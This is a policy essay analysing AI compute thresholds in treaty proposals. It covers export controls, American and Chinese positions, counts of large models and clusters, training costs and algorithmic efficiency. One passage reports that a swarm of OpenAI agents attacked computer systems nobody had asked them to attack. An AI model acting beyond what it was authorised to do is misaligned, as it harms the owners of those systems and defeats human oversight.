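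The controls show that a leading state can restrict a third country's access without that country's agreement, and that the United States is willing to do so to hold back a rival. If a threshold gave the leading states a new reason to worry about hidden training runs, they would already have the legal tools and officials to act on it. The follower states' fear is reasonable, though no treaty has yet confirmed it.

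Access controls also explain less of the follower states' position than the complaint suggests. The 18 allies in the top tier of the Diffusion Framework could buy advanced chips with little restriction before, during and after it. Spain, Italy and New Zealand are among them, and none of the three trains models that rival the best American ones. China has been the main target of the controls since 2022, yet it is the only leading state besides the United States. The comparison shows that free access to chips is not enough to make a country a leader, and that restricted access does not always prevent it from becoming one. It doesn't show that controls are harmless, because China also has a huge economy, many engineers and its own chip industry, and DeepSeek's rationing suggests that a shortage of computing power hurts even there.

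The most obvious obstacle is cost. Scher and colleagues estimated that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 32,000 needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would cost about $1 billion. The chips would also draw more than 20 megawatts continuously, not counting cooling, and in many countries the grid already fails to meet demand. Renting is much cheaper, at roughly the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for the computing in such a run. Losing access to computing services could therefore matter more to a middle-income country than losing the right to buy chips. The rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals only for companies from China, Macau and the embargoed countries, so a Brazilian company can still rent abroad.

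Skilled people are even scarcer. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies together employ about 5,000 technical staff. They also cite David Luan, who headed Amazon's research lab for general AI and guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a very large budget to build a frontier model. A poor country that trained such a person would have trouble keeping them, because the large clusters and high salaries are elsewhere. Access controls may make this worse, since engineers go where the chips are, but scientists were leaving poor countries long before any controls on chips existed.

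The complaint about chips is therefore most convincing from countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which have companies with the money and electricity for large data centres but now need Washington's permission to fill them with chips. Haiti or South Sudan would gain little from the right to buy 32,000 H100s and more from dependable access to models that others have trained. Both the MIRI draft and the Diffusion Framework let the owners of the best closed models, or their government, decide who could use them.

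## The leading states' objection that they are asked to give up the most

Many Americans would refuse a compute threshold, although the follower states' complaint depends on the leading states accepting one. These Americans regard a rule that binds only the leaders as unequal in itself. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would stop American companies from using their largest clusters as they intended, but it would not affect anything Portuguese companies had planned. Other Americans would accept limits conditionally, and in the best-known proposal the condition is that the United States keeps its controls on chips.

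### The American refusal

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. When a reporter asked President Trump about it a day later, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said there could be guardrails but named none, and he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also wanted some safety measures but said that losing the edge over China would threaten national security.

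Later that month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which wouldn't weaken anyone's models. The administration therefore seems to object to limits on training rather than to all agreements with China, and it might tolerate a trigger that only required reports.

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, had already made a fuller case against binding limits. They regard technological dominance as a key part of American security, so they think the United States would give up a great deal under a treaty that limited its AI. They also object that many governments that want a say in the rules build no AI themselves, and they believe numerous countries are working together to hold American AI back. They expect rivals to cheat, as states do when their security or prosperity is threatened, and to use the time to catch up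 or even race ahead. They think dialogue about safety is wise, but "it would be foolish for the United States to tie its own hands".

Part of this argument depends on AI not being very dangerous. McBride and Thierer wrote in January 2025 that AI was unlikely to create new biological or nuclear threats. That confidence is harder to share after the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The prediction that rivals will cheat doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, and it is harder to answer.

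Even some supporters of a cap accept that the United States would lose the most. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead under the MIRI treaty, since American companies could no longer use their advantage in chips to train much better models. They think the danger of superintelligence justifies that loss.

A rule can require the leading states to give up the most and still be fair if the largest models are also the most likely source of the danger. The United States would have a much stronger objection if China ignored the threshold. Similarly, when governments close a fishing ground to let the stock recover, the country with the largest fleet can fairly object if another country's boats keep fishing there.

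### Amodei's two essays

Amodei tries to meet that objection. In the September essay he gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the incident with OpenAI's agents persuaded him that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He wants "pacing", by which he means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

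1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as possible.

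None of these steps is a compute threshold, but the plan raises the same problem because its limit falls on the leaders. Amodei answers that companies in democracies should slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes the essay as saying that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead". Amodei fears that if the slowdown went further, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and perhaps gain the means to dominate democracies militarily.

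The lead limits the total delay, however gently the companies slow down. Suppose that it is seven months, which is about what one estimate gives. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese ones carried on as before, the lead would last 14 months, and American models would end up seven months behind where they would have been. If the Americans stopped completely, the lead would be gone in seven months, with the same delay. (This assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. To the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models, a slower America would also mean a slower China.)

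Access controls matter so much to Amodei because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. According to Shultz, the September essay recommends selling China neither AI chips nor the machines that make them. It also calls for better security at AI companies and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on answers from someone else's model. Anthropic had made a similar argument in May 2026, crediting the democracies' lead in computing power partly to export controls. The Decoder reported that, according to Anthropic, Chinese developers stay close to the frontier partly through smuggled chips and data centres abroad.

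In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic also took some voluntary steps, including delaying one large training run by six weeks. But Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

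On China, Amodei restates the third step as international coordination "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei asks Congress for three bills on controls of chips or chipmaking equipment, namely MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei is thus willing to accept limits at the frontier, including on his own company, provided that the access controls stay. The controls burden China first, but also countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, since the American rule of November 2026 already covers their data centres in order to restrict Chinese companies.

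Amodei has a commercial interest in some of what he argues, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Shultz regards distillation as a business problem that Amodei presents as a security threat. Shultz also points out that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. The worry about a one-sided slowdown remains despite both criticisms, because even a cautious Chinese developer might continue if it expected to overtake its competitors.

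Leavy (2026) thinks, in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, that any slowdown would be self-sabotage. This objection is weak against a slowdown that stops when the lead runs out, but nobody can measure the lead precisely enough to know when to stop.

### Whether the lead is long enough

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has the opposite complaint. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. A domestic slowdown therefore can't be enough, and an international agreement is probably necessary.

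In the group's model, if every improved model from January 2027 had to wait 60 to 90 days, AI would take over AI research completely about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. In the same model, the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the waiting period are very uncertain, but they would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for the delay to reach the many years he thinks are needed.

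Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China down, presumably in part through access controls. Lifland differs from Amodei mostly in the order of these steps. Amodei would keep the controls throughout and coordinate with China as far as possible, whereas Lifland would pause first and race only as a last resort.

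Whether Lifland is right about "many years" depends on how hard it is to make very capable AI safe, which nobody knows. But if he is even roughly right, the United States can't avoid needing a deal with China by being careful at home, so what China would want matters a good deal.

### China's double position

A compute threshold, even one set close to the frontier, would cover China as a leading state. Chinese developers have less computing power than their American competitors, but they can concentrate what they have. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, China has enough chips to match the largest American training runs. The largest cluster at the time had about 100,000 chips.

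American controls already restrict China's supply of chips. According to an analysis that Anthropic cited, Huawei's chips would provide 4 per cent of the computing capacity of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if present trends continue. If China couldn't get that many, a cap would hold the United States back more than China, because the shortage would have stopped Chinese developers anyway. A cap on everyone might therefore suit Beijing, which is close to what McBride and Thierer fear.

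Amodei's terms would suit China much less, because it would accept a limit at the frontier and still be short of chips. Anthropic itself said, in an earlier report on recursive self-improvement quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, that a meaningful slowdown needs leading developers in several countries "agreeing to stop under the same conditions". Chinese negotiators could reply that the conditions are hardly the same if one side may buy chips and the other may not.

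Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not sign a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten throttling, presumably of China's AI development, and to drop it in exchange for a deal in which both countries slow down. The threat gives China a reason to agree only if agreeing would spare it the throttling. If export controls are the means, the United States would find it hard to make that offer while also insisting on keeping the controls whatever China does. A negotiator can use the controls to keep the lead or trade them for a treaty, but every chip sold under the treaty shortens the lead. Hsiao notes that Amodei himself concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may be unachievable.

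Keeping the lead can also be dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. Chinese leaders might then move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI. If so, access controls that last too long could make both countries less safe.

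China's third role is as a spokesman for developing countries, to which Xi offered an open-source AI network in September. Its complaint about chips resembles Malaysia's, but the two countries' interests could diverge in a negotiation. Washington might offer China more chips in return for a cap, and that bargain would not help a Malaysian company. Developing countries also depend on Chinese developers more than they used to. According to Leavy, users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open model, three billion times in six months. If a cap stopped Qwen's developer from training larger versions, a start-up in Nairobi would be left waiting for better free models. The start-up would bear part of a leading state's burden even if nobody restricted its access to chips.

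### The Digital Markets Act

The EU has already tried a neutral size threshold that falls mainly on the companies of a leading state. Its Digital Markets Act of 2022 puts special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose online platforms many businesses need in order to reach customers. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own products above a competitor's. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

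- It has had an annual turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same platform service in at least three member states.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- It has had that many users in each of the last three years.

The text names no company or country. The European Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers in September 2023 and added Booking in May 2024. None of the seven had a European parent. Six belonged to American groups, including Booking.com, which has its headquarters in Amsterdam, and the seventh, TikTok's owner ByteDance, is Chinese.

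American officials call this discrimination. When the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Act in April 2025, the White House called the fines economic extortion. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital rules that he said discriminated against American technology and gave China's largest companies "a complete pass". In December the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming the French AI developer Mistral as one example. The Commission answered that its rules apply equally to every company operating in the EU.

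Trump was wrong about the complete pass, since China's ByteDance was among the first six. The Commission can also reasonably say that very large platforms have a power over other businesses that small ones lack. But the Americans have some evidence about motive. The Commission first proposed thresholds of €6.5 billion in turnover and €65 billion in market value. Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, wanted €10 billion and €100 billion. He told the *Financial Times* in 2021 that the law should concentrate on the five biggest American companies, perhaps with China's Alibaba, and shouldn't include a European one just to please President Biden. Lawmakers settled on figures in between, which were worded as neutrally as both proposals.

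The choice of what to measure also matters. The Act's list of covered platforms includes search engines, app stores and social networks, but not music streaming, where Sweden's Spotify is the largest company. There may be good reasons for leaving it out, but an American who suspects the Europeans of protecting their own companies won't find them in the thresholds. Negotiators of a compute threshold would face similar suspicions over whether to count refinement or only pre-training, and whether to regulate training runs or computing clusters. They would do better to explain how each choice relates to danger than to point out that the treaty doesn't name anyone.

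The United States would have a weaker case against a compute treaty than against the Digital Markets Act, because Europeans wrote the Act without an American vote. An international threshold could bind the United States and China only if both agreed to it, so they could hold out for a threshold level and a way of counting compute that suited them. A follower state could also refuse to sign, but its refusal would do little to stop the United States and China from settling the terms.

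## Which states are caught at each threshold

Which states a compute threshold would bind depends on how high negotiators set it and on whether they apply it to training runs or to clusters, since a cluster threshold can also bind a country that only hosts the chips. Supporters and critics mostly assume that a threshold would bind the United States and China and hardly any other state.

### Where the chips are

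In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The remaining share, roughly 18 per cent, is spread across the many follower states.

Epoch worked from customs records and figures for domestic production. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate, explains that customs records are unusually informative here because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The report puts the American share at 78 per cent for the first half of 2026, so the lead is growing. It also gives China about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number. Chinese buyers depend more on weaker chips, partly because of export controls, so China's share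 would be almost twice as large under a rule that counted chips rather than H100-equivalents.

Customs records show where importers declared the chips, which isn't always where the chips stayed. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks the gap is consistent with smuggling. In a separate study, it estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Because this range is so wide, China's share is much less certain than America's.

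An older dataset covers large clusters instead of imports. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States has about 75 per cent of total performance and China 15 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) used the same kind of data and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

### Location, ownership and use

Sorting the chips by owner changes the shares again. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power. Including them would raise the share to about 8 per cent.

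| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% |
| Large clusters in May 2025, by location | About 75% | 15% or more |
| Capacity at the end of 2025, by owner | 71% for the five largest companies alone | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Some of their chips are in other countries, and many are used by other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company, so it attributes very few to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing power. A company that leases chips may also rent them on, as in a 2025 plan for Oracle to lease a cluster in Abilene, Texas, to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, they count towards Malaysia by location but towards China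 by use.

A treaty has to say which of these connections makes a state responsible. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) distinguishes the country where a company is headquartered from the country where it operates. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, while Vietnamese companies hold one position. Liu and Turobov stress that neither connection alone gives a government control.

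The United Arab Emirates would be a difficult case. Epoch AI's 2025 list of clusters includes a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and operate with American companies. One gigawatt of it, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI. Epoch guesses, very roughly, that this part would have the computing power of 2.5 million H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in about 28 hours.

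If OpenAI trained a model in the United Arab Emirates, a treaty that held states responsible for training runs on their territory would bind the Emirates. A treaty that held states responsible for their own companies would bind the United States, but American or international inspectors would still need Emirati permission to enter the site. Under a threshold based on cluster size, the Emirates would have duties even if nobody ever trained a large model there.

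It is probably fairest to make the developer's home state responsible for testing and, if necessary, stopping the run, and to ask the host only for access and records. Most of the burden would then stay with the United States. This would not help France, which would be both host and home state. The same list includes a planned one-gigawatt campus there, with half a million chips and the French developer Mistral named as a user. India, Saudi Arabia and South Korea also had clusters at least this large on the list, although some of these plans may have changed since.

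### Models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

The most detailed public count of large models dates from mid-2025, when Epoch AI named 33 that had probably taken at least 10^25 operations to train. Their developers came from four countries:

| Country | Developers | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Of these, above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 26 | 2 |
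| China | ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu | 4 | 0 |
| France | Mistral | 2 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of 10^25 would have caught both leading states, the United States and China, and two follower states. A threshold of 10^26 would have caught only the United States. The largest model from outside the United States was Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 × 10^25, and the largest from a follower state was Mistral Large 2, at 2.1 × 10^25. Only a threshold between those two figures would have caught the two leading states and no others.

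Nobody could have confidently set a threshold in the gap between the two models, because the gap is only a factor of 1.7 and the compute estimates can be off by more than that. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch inferred the compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Saudi Arabia is on the list because of one model estimated at 1.1 × 10^25, and a slightly lower estimate would take the country off. Epoch also found 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 but could not rule out, including the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance.

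Two models are estimated to be above 10^26. The estimate for xAI's Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26, is fairly precise, but Epoch calls its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 speculative. If Claude Opus 4 was in fact below 10^26, only xAI had crossed the threshold that California and New York use.

A model's nationality can also be debatable. The table assigns each model to its parent company's country, so everything from Google counts as American. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* instead uses the location of the institutions where the model's authors work, so one model can count for several countries. A model that Google's researchers in London helped to build could then count as both British and American, and Britain might have to decide whether it had any duties.

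Developers have trained many more models since mid-2025, but few publish the compute they used. In *AI leaders say they want transparency* (2026), Bachler and two colleagues at Our World in Data argue that AI companies already track these figures and should have to publish them. Without published figures, treaty negotiators would not know which developers their threshold covered when they agreed on it.

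More recent data suggest that training is still very concentrated. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds, using figures from August 2026, that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch's database. This is a share of total compute, so a French model could also have crossed 10^25 and still make up very little of the total if a few American runs were enormous.

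China could certainly cross 10^26 if it has not done so already. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. If Colossus 2 has the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that its owner planned in 2025, Horinger has about 100,000, enough to complete a 10^26 training run in a month. A 10^26 threshold can therefore reasonably be said to bind both the United States and China, even though the only models known to have crossed it by mid-2025 were American.

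### Forecasts to 2028

A fixed threshold catches more models each year as developers use more compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, tried to predict how many. They assume that the total compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40 per cent of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions that held between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, about 90 per cent of training compute went into models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest one.

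A forecast published in April 2025 estimates that by the end of 2028 there will be 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). At the time of publication, there were about 30 above 10^25 and 2 above 10^26. The forecast implies that the number above 10^26 will roughly triple every year, while the number above 10^25 will grow by about 60 per cent a year.

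Epoch's list of 33 models fits the forecast's starting point, but it dates from only a few months later, so it hardly tests the growth rate. For a rough comparison, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A steady growth rate between those points gives about 120 at the end of 2028, above Kumar and Manning's middle estimate but within their interval.

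Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's database of notable models, so they are not independent. The database leaves out many smaller models. By May 2025 at least 324 models had passed 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch considered only 156 of them notable. Epoch's projection for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 ranges from about 10 if investment stalls to about 80 if it booms.

Neither forecast covers the number of states. The 33 models in Epoch's list came from 12 developers, seven of them American. If American companies released models more often, the number of models could grow fivefold without adding a new country. But Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scale, as xAI and Mistral began to do, and some of the new ones will probably be outside the United States and China. A fixed threshold of 10^25 already caught two follower states in 2025 and is likely to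 catch more by 2028.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest run to date. Set at a tenth of that run, it would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with hardly any growth. On the mid-2025 list, where the largest run was Grok-3's, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25. Every model with a compute estimate above that was American. Such a threshold, like the rising one that Belfield favours, would spare the follower states, but it might also spare China, which the US government would be unlikely to accept.

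### The thresholds in treaty proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numerical thresholds. The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has the lowest thresholds. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. Two of the proposals state their cluster limits in FLOP/s, converted in the table at 10^15 FLOP/s per H100.

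| Proposal | Training run: duties begin | Training run: forbidden | Cluster: duties begin | Cluster: forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | No limit given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No limit given | 10^25 FLOP | No limit given | No limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |

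The duties also differ. Scher and colleagues would monitor runs and clusters above the lower limits, while Miotti and colleagues would require a licence, as would Aguirre.

The caps on training runs differ by up to a factor of a thousand. A cap of 10^27 would have stopped none of the models on Epoch's 2025 list, since even Grok-3 used less than half that much compute. A cap of 10^25 would have ruled out new versions of models that American, Chinese, French and Saudi developers had already built. The cap of 10^24 that Scher and colleagues propose would have ruled out even more models.

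Limits on cluster size can be much stricter than the accompanying limits on training runs. *A Narrow Path* would cap runs at 10^27 operations, but the largest cluster it permits would need almost eight years at 40 per cent utilisation to perform that many. The cluster limit would therefore be the effective constraint on what anyone could train. It would also forbid a Saudi project that had hardly begun to compete, a planned cluster for the state-backed company Humain. The cluster's first stage has 18,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, each considerably faster than an H100.

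Aguirre's limits are easier to reconcile with each other, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in nine or ten months. The limits would still require licences for clusters of 1,000 H100s, which a medium-sized cloud company could easily afford.

A fixed cluster limit catches more countries over time, even if their shares of the world's chips never grow. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a country that kept the same share of these additions would be adding about ten times as much each quarter after two and a half years.

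### What it costs to cross each line

The number of chip-hours a run needs indicates who could cross a threshold. An H100 with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour at 40 per cent utilisation. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000.

The table assumes a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Prices vary with the supplier and contract length, and each extra dollar per chip-hour adds $69 million to the cost of the larger run and $690,000 to the cost of the smaller one.

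| Training run | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 6,900 | $21,000 | 3 or 4 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | $210,000 | 32 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 690,000 | $2.1 million | 320 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $21 million | 3,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $210 million | 32,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 690 million | $2.1 billion | 320,000 |

These costs cover only the final run, not staff, data or failed experiments. They are three times Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimates, which work out at about $1 per chip-hour. Our World in Data puts runs of 10^23 at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which fits the higher rate better. Chips have also become scarce. The Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on new computing capacity and warns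 that rising costs could price out researchers.

A training run of 10^26 operations costs $210 million, which is more than any university and most companies can afford. A rich government could pay for one, and so could a large oil company such as Aramco. Price alone would therefore not keep every follower state below the threshold, but most of these states have no developer that could spend the money well. For the next year or two, a threshold at this level would probably affect only the United States, China and perhaps one or two others.

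At 10^24, by contrast, a run costs $2.1 million, which a well-funded start-up or a national research programme could afford. Scher and colleagues would forbid it. They would start monitoring at runs that cost about as much as a second-hand car. A university group in Chile or Kenya could pay for such a run out of an ordinary research grant, but would need inspectors' approval before starting it.

The limit of 16 H100s applies even more widely. Nvidia's standard server holds eight, so two servers reach the limit, and anyone who owns more would have to put them in a monitored facility. According to the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, the world has about 20 million frontier AI chips. A country with one in every 100,000 would have about 200, or about 12 times the limit. Universities, hospitals and companies in dozens of countries presumably own clusters of that size, although nobody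 has counted them.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need. For 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100s, the estimate is between 10,000 and 30,000. These figures include data centres of every kind, many of which contain no AI chips, so an inspector would have to find out which ones do.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because someone could connect many small clusters, or hide them, and train a forbidden model on all of them together. On their own, 16 H100s, which fill two servers, would need about five years at 40 per cent utilisation to perform 10^24 operations. The threshold is meant to help enforcement, but it would also burden a university that never intended to train such a model. A treaty could reduce that burden by letting small owners register their chips and keep them on their own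 premises, with occasional inspections, but this would raise the risk that some of the chips disappear.

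## Whether training compute still identifies the leading states

Counting large training runs identifies the leading states only if the largest runs produce the most capable models, and in 2025 they didn't always. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train and that OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, took about 6.6 × 10^25, less than a seventh as much. GPT-5 still scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests, while Grok 4 scored 147. On these estimates, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered Grok 4 but not the more capable GPT-5. Epoch calls both compute estimates speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for GPT-5 to have used more compute than Grok 4.

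Both developers are American, so the threshold would still have bound the United States. If the same thing happened between developers in different countries, the threshold could bind the wrong state.

### Access and performance

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It improves when researchers find better ways to design or train models. Improvements in both algorithmic efficiency and hardware reduced the cost of training a program to classify photographs with 93 per cent accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

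Their model separates the two causes:

performance = f_a(b), with b = f_h(i)

Here i is the money a developer invests, f_h gives the number of operations b that the money buys, and f_a gives the performance those operations produce. Cheaper chips improve f_h, so more developers can afford to cross a compute threshold. Better algorithms improve f_a, so a model at the threshold can do more.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also produce a better model from the same compute, so the leading developers get further (the performance effect). If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a developer needs only about 1.7 × 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26 to train a year earlier. A developer that still uses 10^26 gets a model that would have taken 6 × 10^26 with the old methods.

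Neither effect changes the ranking as long as everyone has the same algorithms. Whoever uses the most compute still has the best model, and Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to keep discovering new capabilities first. But they also expect these investors to keep some advances private, which would widen their lead. Compute would then be a less reliable measure of who leads, because a developer's position would depend on its compute multiplied by its efficiency, and an inspector can count only the compute. A company with methods twice as efficient as its rival's can match the rival with half the compute.

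*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from MIRI, cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from a threefold to a 60-fold fall each year in the compute needed to reach a given capability. A single rate may also be misleading, because many improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves a tenth of the compute at 10^20 operations and three quarters at 10^25. An improvement discovered at the frontier would then help OpenAI more than it would help a university, and access to a given capability would spread more slowly than the headline rates suggest.

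### Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company's training had become efficient enough for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, to take fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That figure includes the training that follows pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

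Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a stronger prediction that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer that put no limit on its internal research might stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26.

If Kaplan is right, a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, like those in California and New York, could let an American company lead the world while reporting on few or none of its models. A cap at 10^26 would fail more seriously because it is meant to stop the leaders, who could carry on below it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on this figure alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

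Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26 operations, and thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26, and that the training run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 might take 1.5 × 10^27. These are an outsider's guesses, but others also put the largest models well above the threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave a figure of roughly 10^27 for leading models. For now, a 10^26 threshold would probably still bind the United States through a few very large models, while missing many others that are nearly as capable.

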